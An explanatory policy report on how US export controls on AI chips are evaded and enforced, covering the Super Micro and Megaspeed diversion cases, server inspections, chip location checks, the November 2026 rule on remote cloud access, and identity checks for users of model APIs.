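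TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later estimated the number of chips at more than two million, and Lennart Heim, co-author of the 2023 proposal on cloud customers, estimated it at nearly three million. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. Before then, checking the list would not have flagged Sophgo, so the best clue was the chip's design, which was unusually large and plainly suited to AI.

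The foundry rule that BIS adopted the same month uses that clue. Under the rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip made with a process of roughly 16 nanometres or finer is an advanced AI chip that needs a licence. The presumption does not apply if the US government trusts the designer. Otherwise the foundry, or an approved packaging company, has to confirm that the finished product contains fewer than 30 billion transistors, a limit that rises in later years for some chips. A recent phone processor has about 20 billion transistors, and Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion.

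Counting transistors is a good test because the factory can check a chip's size even if the customer lies about what the chip is for. The rule includes the packaging company in the check because a designer could otherwise order two chips that are each under the limit and join them later. Like the American law on Xinjiang, the rule makes the seller bear the consequences of not knowing. This approach is easier to apply to foundries than to cotton importers because there are very few foundries and they can measure the chips themselves.

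### Super Micro and the hair dryer

The criminal case over Super Micro servers gives the most detailed public account of how a chip diversion gets past a seller's checks. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor they call a "fixer". The account below draws on the Justice Department's summary of the indictment, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, and on *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

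The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which it calls Company-1, to order servers as if the firm would use them itself. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, at least $510 million worth went to China.

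As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and controlled what auditors could see, and the group produced false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. When auditors went to inspect the servers in August 2025, the real ones were already in China, and the group had filled the warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas.

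Some of the replicas were used again for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Sun and a broker unpacked them, loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer so the labels and stickers could be moved, and packed the replicas into Super Micro boxes. Warehouse security cameras recorded them.

The electricity check would probably have exposed the scheme much earlier. At an assumed price of $350,000 a server, $2.5 billion buys about 7,000 servers, which would need at least 70 megawatts to run. That is seven times the level at which BIS recommends extra scrutiny, and about what 60,000 American homes use. A buyer can forge a lease for a building of that size, but the local electricity company would know whether anyone had asked for the power.

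The holds also needed protection from the people who gained from the sales. A compliance officer who can stop a shipment is of little use if a board member can restart it, and neither the sales staff nor the customer should help choose the auditor. Supermicro says the accused broke its policies and deceived the company too. Its chief executive said it had cut ties with them, and its independent directors opened an investigation. *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) states that the company is not a defendant.

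Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left the board, and Chang had not appeared in court by then. A court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 because Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Sun's plea makes the scheme's general outline hard to dispute, but it does not prove what Liaw or Chang knew or did.

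### How many servers to inspect

Inspectors cannot examine every server, but they can detect missing ones by checking a random sample. Suppose a customer has received 1,000 servers and secretly sold 50 of them. An inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's sales records and asks to see those machines. Each one has a 95 percent chance of being there, so the chance that all 60 are there is 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 5 percent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one server missing.

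The size of the site hardly affects how many servers an inspector needs to check. If 5 percent of the servers are missing, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of finding a gap, even in a data centre with 100,000 servers. Smaller thefts are much harder to catch. If only 1 percent are missing, a sample of 60 finds a gap about 45 percent of the time, and the inspector needs to check about 300 to get back to 95 percent.

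The calculation only works if a replica cannot pass for a real server. An inspector who just reads the sticker and sees a plausible metal box has no chance of finding a swap, even if every server in the building is a fake. If the inspector recognises one fake in five and 5 percent of the servers have been replaced, each check has a 1 percent chance of exposing a fake, and 60 checks catch the swap less than half the time. Making each check better at detecting fakes is at least as valuable as doing more checks.

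The surest test is to have the server report the identity built into its chips or finish a calculation at the expected speed. This takes longer than reading a label, but 60 machines can run the test at once. The inspector should choose the serial numbers on the day of the visit, from the seller's records rather than the customer's. If the customer has several sites, teams should visit them at the same time so that the customer can't show the same 500 servers at one site on Monday and another on Thursday.

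Inspectors cannot run servers that are still in boxes, because the machines have no power. But an honest buyer has little reason to leave $150 million worth of fast-ageing hardware in a warehouse for months, so boxes still sealed long after delivery are suspicious, and refusing to open them is much more so. Huang has said that Nvidia blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed because it would not open some of its boxes, according to a Fortune headline.

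### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), Commerce officials noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singapore police also inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

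Nvidia's decision bound only Nvidia, and BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Commerce Entity List until 23 November 2026, some 17 months later. It also listed six related firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything under US export rules, and BIS will presume that licence applications should be refused. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diversion. The rule does not say that a diversion had taken place. Megaspeed says that it conducted "lawful business" and that Alice Huang left in August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Singapore was still running its own investigation when BIS listed the firms (Liang, *Megaspeed on US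 blacklist*, 2026).

On 8 December the case became linked to Super Micro's. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced new charges against Liaw, Chang and Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese national. Prosecutors say the three diverted servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers, among others, and that some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. Shao allegedly financed the purchases and used companies he owned to hide who the servers were for, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The indictment does not charge Megaspeed or Nvidia.

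If that is right, blacklisting Megaspeed would not have stopped orders placed in the names of Shao's companies. A seller would have had to ask who was paying for them. Oreskovic also reports that Jensen Huang admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and that he continued it after Nvidia stopped selling to her company. There is no public evidence that this affected any of Nvidia's decisions. But a bank would not let an executive help vet a customer with whom they have a personal tie, and a chip seller can easily adopt the same rule.

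### Chips that can be asked where they are

Inspections happen every few months at best. Some researchers and lawmakers want chips to confirm their own location continuously, and the physics is fairly simple. In 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described a method for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a built-in secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took.

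Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a question and gets the correct answer within 3 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least about 25 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler could not get around this by putting a relay in Malaysia, because the relay would not have the chip's key and would have to pass the question on to Shenzhen and wait for the answer.

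A quick response is therefore strong evidence of a chip's location, but a slow one could just mean a congested network. A missing response is also ambiguous, as some legitimate data centres keep their machines off the internet. The method also fails if someone extracts the key from the chip, which is difficult but probably possible for a well-equipped state laboratory. The method would work best for choosing which customers to inspect. A company whose 4,000 chips have stopped responding should be visited before one whose chips all respond from the right city.

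The Chip Security Act would make something like this compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location check on advanced chips before export, using either hardware or software. Exporters would have to report chips that turn up in the wrong place. Supporters would have to reintroduce any version that Congress has not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

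Nvidia has objected most strongly to any mechanism that would let someone control or disable a chip remotely. In August 2025 its chief security officer argued that a back door or "kill switch" would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. This is a serious objection to a kill switch but a much weaker one to a location check, which only requires the chip to respond to a query. The worry that location checks would hurt sales is better founded. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market, and customers elsewhere may also dislike the supplier knowing where their machines are.

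Nvidia's own work has since undercut the claim that location checks are impractical. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the company had built software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers would choose whether to install it. The software is useful to data centres that want to track their own equipment, but smugglers will not install it, so it would have to be a condition of sale to do much against diversion.

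### How many chips get through

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its rules in April 2025.

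The Super Micro case makes the lowest figures look doubtful. Servers worth $510 million allegedly went to China in about three weeks of 2025. At $300,000 to $400,000 for an eight-chip server, that would be 10,000 to 14,000 chips, which would match the low estimate for all of 2024. If everything Company-1 bought went to China, the total was 50,000 to 67,000 chips over two years. These figures depend on an assumed price, and officials' descriptions are not entirely consistent. One FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", which would make each one implausibly expensive unless he was counting whole racks.

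By November 2026 the government had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration. Huang's statement to reporters in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted no longer holds. The true amount of smuggling must be larger than what investigators have found, but estimates of how much larger are guesses, because nobody has tested a random sample of the chips on sale, as laboratories did for cotton. None of the estimates counts the chips that Chinese companies rent, legally or illegally, in other countries.

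## Checking cloud customers

Instead of smuggling advanced chips, a Chinese company can rent them in another country and use them over the internet. Until November 2026, the data centre generally needed no American licence to accept such a customer, so it had little legal reason to find out who the customer was.

The gap goes back to January 2009, when BIS concluded in an advisory opinion, a letter explaining how its rules apply, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export rules cover goods, software and technology, and a customer who uses a distant computer receives none of these, only the results of its own calculations. The gap mattered little while anyone could buy a good computer. After the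 chip controls of October 2022, however, a firm in Jakarta that needed a licence to sell a server to a company in Shanghai could let that company use the same server remotely without one.

BIS could have worked around its own opinion by making limits on renting a condition of each licence to export chips, but it has not historically done so (Tan 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). It lacks that option for data centres inside the United States, because selling chips to a company operating there is not an export.

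### What Chinese companies rented

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Tan lists several larger customers. Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 chips. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have also sought, though not necessarily obtained, access to restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

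Tan, writing in May 2026, described these rentals as perfectly legal, which was the usual reading at the time. However, BIS had warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to train a model could need a licence if the supplier knew that the model would support weapons or military intelligence. A provider that asked nothing about its customer's purpose was therefore taking a small legal risk. The rentals were also conducted openly. Much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia will go to Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the technology industry, calls the Malaysian route legal by design because the US government chose the system that allowed it.

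The total amount of computing that Chinese companies rent is uncertain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's AI computing power by more than 60 percent. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, traces the figure to reports of 670,000 chips of the H100 class. Cloud companies do not publish what share of their capacity Chinese customers use, so the estimate rests on an assumption about that share. The Tencent contract covers 15,000 newer chips, equal to roughly 34,000 H100s, so it would take about twenty such contracts to reach 670,000. That is a lot, but possible for a country with several AI companies as large as Tencent.

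Tan doubts that the individual rentals matter much, because 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. That is true of the very largest models, but a smaller cluster can do more than Tan suggests. INF Tech's chips had nearly three times the computing power of the 2,048 older chips on which DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

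Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal for checks on cloud customers relied on the provider's power to limit or cut off a customer's access. They wanted the US government and the industry to agree on a threshold of computing power that would cover only developers of the most advanced models. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report the high-risk ones. The government would adjust the threshold as the technology changed, hire people to run the scheme, and persuade other countries to adopt similar checks, since customers could otherwise switch to a provider abroad.

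In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule, closer to a bank's customer checks. It would have required American providers of rented computing to have a written programme for identifying foreign customers. The provider would have verified each foreign customer's identity and collected their name, address, email address, telephone number, method and source of payment, and the IP addresses they logged in from. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have identified its beneficial owners. In practice, providers would have had to ask all their customers whether they were foreign.

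The proposal also covered foreign resellers. An American provider would have had to ensure that each one ran a similar programme, and drop any that did not. It would also have had to certify its own programme to the department every year. Separately, it would have had to report any foreign customer whose work could produce a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The department estimated the cost at between about $270,000 and about $172 million, a wide range that mainly reflects uncertainty about what providers were already doing.

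Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the reports on training runs, but the identity checks were based on an order from Trump's first term. In May 2026 Tan still described the cloud as largely unregulated. Even if the department had adopted the proposal, it would not have covered INF Tech, whose American chips were in an Indonesian company's data centre, because the rules applied only to American providers and their resellers.

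### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, set out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule controls the chips and does not reclassify renting as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another Country Group D:5 country. This applies wherever the data centre is, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

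Most of the data centres concerned already have their chips, so the rule also covers changes of use. If an operator bought chips for Malaysian banks and later starts renting a large number of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence at that point, even though the chips have not moved. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies whether or not the operator took part in the original export. The rule also covers chips in foreign-made servers, because it lacks the exemption that American export rules usually give to foreign products with a small share of American content.

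"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across the chips. The count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot split a customer's chips between linked buildings and count each building separately.

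The headquarters test works as it does for chip sales, except that the operator also has to look beyond its immediate customer. The control covers direct and indirect access, so it applies when users in Shenzhen get access through a Singapore reseller. The rule also requires "robust due diligence" from data centres, foreign chip foundries and exporters, who must find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls part of a customer, even through other companies. This duty is broader than the licence requirement. A Singapore company with a 30 percent Chinese shareholder does not need a licence on that ground alone, but the operator has to know about the shareholder to judge who controls the company.

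Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". For an operator that expects to replace its chips every few years, losing access to the next generation may be worse than a fine.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users or products for online shoppers. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. Chinese internet companies run some of the world's largest recommender systems, so the exemption could cover a lot of computing.

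The rule's other main requirement is that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if somebody files monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only this licence, so an American cloud company in Malaysia that rents large numbers of chips to a Chinese company is still subject to the first requirement. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and has threatened import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion.

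### An operator applies the rule

Suppose a data centre operator in Johor, Malaysia, has 50 racks of Nvidia chips, and a Singapore company asks to rent 20 of them for three years. The rule largely leaves the operator to decide what robust due diligence means, and BIS's 2025 guidance for chip sellers is the obvious place to start.

The operator traces the company's owners to the ultimate parent. If that parent is in Hangzhou, the order needs a licence, because 20 racks are far above the threshold. If the parent is in Singapore, the operator asks who will use the machines. A company that will use them itself should be able to describe its product and engineers, while one that will sublet them should name its customers and agree to ask them the same questions. If Chinese engineers arrive with hard drives, which is one of the documented ways around chip controls, the operator has reason to ask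 again.

The operator then adds up the computing it provides to all customers from the listed countries, at this site and any linked one. The summaries of the rule leave some doubt about whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them combined. Wiley writes of computing provided to an entity headquartered in a listed country, while Morrison Foerster writes of companies, in the plural. If the limit applies to each customer, a data centre could rent four racks to each of ten Chinese companies without a licence. Otherwise, the second company would take it over the limit. A cautious operator will assume the combined limit. Morrison Foerster suggests considering whether to keep the machines for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

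An operator should keep checking its customers after the contract starts. If a Chinese company buys the Singapore customer in the second year, the operator will be providing 20 racks to a company with a Chinese parent and will need a licence that it did not need at signing. The contract should therefore require customers to report changes of ownership and let the operator suspend the service if they do not. Operators should expect BIS to examine them as well as their customers, as it did with Megaspeed.

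### What 12 million TPP buys

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's published speeds for the chips in its GB200 racks come to about 10,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, or about 40,000 TPP. A rack holds 72 of these chips:

72 × 40,000 = 2.88 million TPP

Four racks therefore come to about 11.5 million TPP, just under the threshold, and five come to 14.4 million, which is over it. The limit is 300 individual chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 of the older H100 chips, or about 15,800 each, so the limit for H100s is about 760.

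This threshold is low by industry standards. Four racks cost perhaps $12 million to $15 million and draw about half a megawatt, far below the 10 megawatts at which BIS advises chip sellers to look more closely at a data centre. All the contracts that made the news are many times larger. INF Tech's 2,300 chips come to nearly eight times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 slightly slower chips come to about 45 times.

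A customer with four GB200 racks could still complete the final training run of a model like DeepSeek's V3 in a little over five months, or sooner with better training methods. DeepSeek reported that V3's final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips with the same TPP as the H100. V3 is two years old, and a customer that stayed under the threshold could not train a model near today's frontier in any useful time, but most companies could train a useful specialised model on four racks. The threshold is also fixed for now, so customers will reach it with fewer machines as chips get faster, which is why Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that somebody would revise.

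### One customer, four providers

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants 16 racks, or 46 million TPP. If it rents them all in one place, the operator needs a licence. Instead, it rents four racks from each of four unrelated companies in Osaka, Mumbai, Oslo and Madrid. Each provider traces the customer to its Chinese parent, counts 11.5 million TPP and correctly concludes that it needs no licence. The customer does not have to lie, because none of the providers has any reason to ask what it rents elsewhere.

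Tan also notes that customers can spread a large training job over several clusters to hide its size. The concept of linked data centres probably does not help here, because the four providers have no connection with each other and may never find out if the customer joins the machines through its own software. American export law also forbids transactions arranged to evade it, so the customer may be breaking the law anyway. But a prosecutor would have to know about all four contracts to notice, and would then have to pursue a customer in Shanghai.

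Splitting computing across sites slows some kinds of work much more than others. Four teams running separate experiments are barely slowed. Training one model across four cities is much harder because the machines have to keep combining their results. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which would take about 160 seconds to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the machines had to send that much after every training step of perhaps five seconds, they would spend nearly all their time waiting.

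In 2023, however, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which groups of machines train separately and combine their results only every few hundred steps. With an exchange every 500 steps, those 160 seconds add only about 6 percent to the running time. The researchers tested it on small models, and other groups have since used similar methods for models of 10 billion parameters or more. Distance therefore slows down a customer who splits up a training run, but not by enough to be a reliable safeguard.

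The number of contracts required is a better obstacle. Tencent would need at least 45 providers to rent its 15,000 chips in lots below the threshold, and each extra provider might talk to the authorities. Chinese companies would need close to 900 separate contracts to hide 670,000 H100-class chips in the same way. The rule is therefore likely to work much better against the largest Chinese companies than against a start-up of INF Tech's size, which would need eight.

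Nobody can see how many chips a Chinese company rents in total unless every provider reports its Chinese customers, including the small ones, to one place. The mineral audits failed for a similar reason, because each auditor saw one smelter's purchases from a mine and nobody saw them all. The monthly reports in the new rule cover chips going to American companies in five countries, so they will not show who rents the chips or how many. A short report on each customer with a Chinese parent, giving the number of chips and the dates, would be enough to expose a company that rents from four providers, but only if it rented under its own name. Foreign providers would have to send their customers' names to Washington, and many of their governments would object.

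### What the provider can see

A cloud provider can learn a good deal about a customer's work without opening the customer's files. It needs some of this information to run the machines and bill the customer.

| What the provider can see | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved and hours used | The largest training run the customer could have carried out there | The customer may rent more chips elsewhere |
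| How busy the chips are over the day | Training tends to keep all of them busy day and night, while a service for the public is quieter when its users sleep | Some training consists of running the model over and over, which looks much like serving users |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy, regular exchanges suggest one large model spread over many machines | Methods that combine results rarely produce much less traffic |
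| Data leaving the site | A steady flow of small replies suggests a public service, while one very large file may be a finished model | The customer can send a model out slowly or leave it where it is |
| Payment | Who is behind a company with no obvious income | An agent or an affiliate may pay |

The second row has become less useful. Developers now do much of their training through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. The provider sees a model answering many questions and cannot easily tell whether they come from people or a training program.

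How much else the provider sees depends on what it rents out. If it runs a managed service, where the customer submits a training job and the provider's software runs it, the provider can see which job is running and often the size of the model. If it rents out bare machines, the customer installs its own software, and the provider sees little more than what is in the table. Encryption hides stored files and data travelling over the network. Some recent chips also encrypt data while they work on it, so that not even an engineer with access to the machine can read it. Encryption does not hide the number of chips, the hours they are used, the power they draw or the volume of traffic.

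Privacy terms limit what providers monitor more than technology does. Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, although they could. Banks and hospitals would not put their records on the cloud without that assurance. It seems reasonable for a provider to promise not to read a customer's data but still keep totals of chips, hours and traffic, which reveal very little about an honest customer's business. Microsoft learned enough about the Israeli intelligence unit from its own business records, without reading the unit's files.

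The limits on what a provider can observe will cause the most trouble with the exemption for recommender systems. The rest of the rule depends on who the customer is and how much it rents, which a provider can check, but the exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips. A Chinese video company could rent 100 racks for its recommender system and use 30 of them at night to train a language model. The provider might notice a change in the traffic between machines. More likely, it would rely on a signed statement from the customer, which is the kind of evidence that failed in the cotton trade. A provider that relies on the exemption should at least insist on separate machines for the recommender system, so that a change in how they are used is easier to notice.

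### Objections, and what could still change

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called the rule an important step towards keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The basic argument for the rule is hard to dispute. If it is dangerous for a Chinese company to own a chip, it is probably about as dangerous for the company to use the same chip remotely. A few military uses require the chip itself, but training a model does not.

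Some objections concern how the government made the rule. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), BIS issued it without advance notice or a chance to comment, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The agency also stated publicly that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*). Stan reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. This is a practical problem for data centres, because the officials who will have to answer their questions about linked sites did not draft the definition.

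Morrison Foerster also says some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable. The claims matter because operators relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions when they signed five- to seven-year contracts. If BIS treated those contracts as past violations, an operator that applied for a licence by February would in effect be admitting to one.

Tan raised broader objections in May, before the rule existed. The first was that China might retaliate, as it did by restricting rare earth exports in response to the 2025 rule on subsidiaries of listed companies, which has since been suspended. Tan also argued that the government can use cloud controls as a threat only until it imposes them, and worried that foreign data centres might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. That switch seems unlikely in the short run, because Chinese chipmakers have very few advanced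 chips to export, but a data centre that opens in 2030 may well be able to buy them.

As Tan points out, American agencies can lawfully collect information about foreigners from American cloud providers, so a Chinese company that trains its model on an American cloud may be easier to watch than one that trains at home. This supports allowing some rentals, but only from providers that the agencies can reach, so it doesn't support a rental in Indonesia from an Indonesian company.

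Under the rule, Chinese companies may also still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out. Tan had predicted that restricting only foreign rentals would push Chinese customers towards American ones. If that happens, the United States will have more information about these customers but no power under export law to refuse them.

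The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS that power by letting it control remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). Wise, a lawyer, expects that cloud companies would have to check customers more thoroughly and record individual transactions to comply. The Senate's version covers only rented infrastructure, meaning bare machines and similar services. IAPS objects that a barred company could then train its model on a managed service instead, and wants the bill to cover those too. The House version is broader and seems to cover ordinary software used over the internet, which could include AI models. Like the Chip Security Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

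Companies reacted faster than lawmakers. According to Korean press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders, while data centres with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips and banks had put loans on hold. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis, where Nanos and colleagues work, counts $12.58 billion in cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. This is one firm's count, and it does not separate the effect of the five-country licence from that of the control on renting. Some of this business will resume once licences arrive, and some was presumably what the rule was meant to stop.

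The public can comment on the rule's additions and revisions until 19 January 2027, after which BIS may amend the rule. Morrison Foerster expects most comments to focus on the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres. A higher threshold would spare small customers, but it would also make it easier for a customer to stay under the limit by splitting its use among providers, since it would need fewer of them. Stating clearly whether the limit applies to each customer or to the whole data centre would help every operator and cost the government nothing. But existing providers need their licences by 17 February, four weeks after comments close, so many will have to apply, or drop their Chinese customers, before they know the final threshold.

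## Checking users of model APIs

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent advanced chips can still send requests to a model running on someone else's chips. As of December 2026, no US law generally requires the model's provider to find out who is sending the requests.

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on identifying foreign cloud customers came closest to requiring such checks, but AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Export law does little to fill the gap. BIS has long held that, as with rented computing, letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they cannot download it and receive no code or controlled technology, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The November 2026 rule limits remote use of chips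 but abolishes the export classification for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, as Morrison Foerster notes. A provider with a data centre in Malaysia might still need a licence if one Chinese-owned customer's requests kept more than 300 of the newest Nvidia chips busy, but nobody has tested that reading of the rule, and few customers send that many requests.

Sanctions law forbids some sales. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud services, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. But a ban on serving a particular person does not specify how the provider should identify them. Most checks on API customers are therefore company policy, which the company can change at any time.

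### From an email address to a security key

Providers ask for more proof of identity from customers who want more capable models. OpenAI added its "Verified Organization" tier in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). It lists the current requirements in *API Organization Verification*. Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in spring 2026, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. It explains its procedure in *Identity verification on Claude*.

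A higher tier of programmes serves people who need abilities that the providers otherwise block. OpenAI runs one called Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic offers Mythos, the same underlying model as its public Fable but with fewer safeguards. It first gave Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply under Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Mythos 5.2.

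| Tier | When the provider checks | What the customer shows | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open account | At sign-up | Usually an email address and a way to pay | General models with their ordinary safeguards |
| OpenAI verified organisation | When a customer wants certain models, features or programmes | A physical government photo ID, sometimes a selfie, and for business checks official company details and documents | Advanced models and extra features |
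| Anthropic identity check | For "certain capabilities", or during routine and safety checks | A physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; organisations add their legal name, address and registration number | Capabilities that Anthropic does not list |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber | When a security researcher or organisation seeks access | Evidence of authorised defensive work; individuals also need a hardware security key | More help with tasks such as analysing malware and confirming software flaws |
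| Anthropic's Mythos | When an organisation seeks access | Enough about itself and its work for Anthropic to approve it | The model behind Fable with fewer safeguards |

OpenAI may compare a company's details with official business or tax records and screen it for risk. It also lets each person verify only one account or organisation. The research firm Forrester, in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, expected OpenAI to use the checks to block developers from barred countries and tie each developer to one organisation. OpenAI does not explain individual refusals or manually override them, but a customer who fails keeps the access it already had, so a mistaken refusal does much less harm than a closed account. It still inconveniences a customer who needs the newest model, such as the one in the forum thread *“Organization could not be verified”* who tried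 a passport, a driving licence and a national identity card without success.

Anthropic's triggers for identity checks are vaguer. OpenAI also reserves the right to ask any user for identification, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*. Vague triggers make checks harder to evade, but they also leave honest businesses unable to predict whether a check will interrupt their work.

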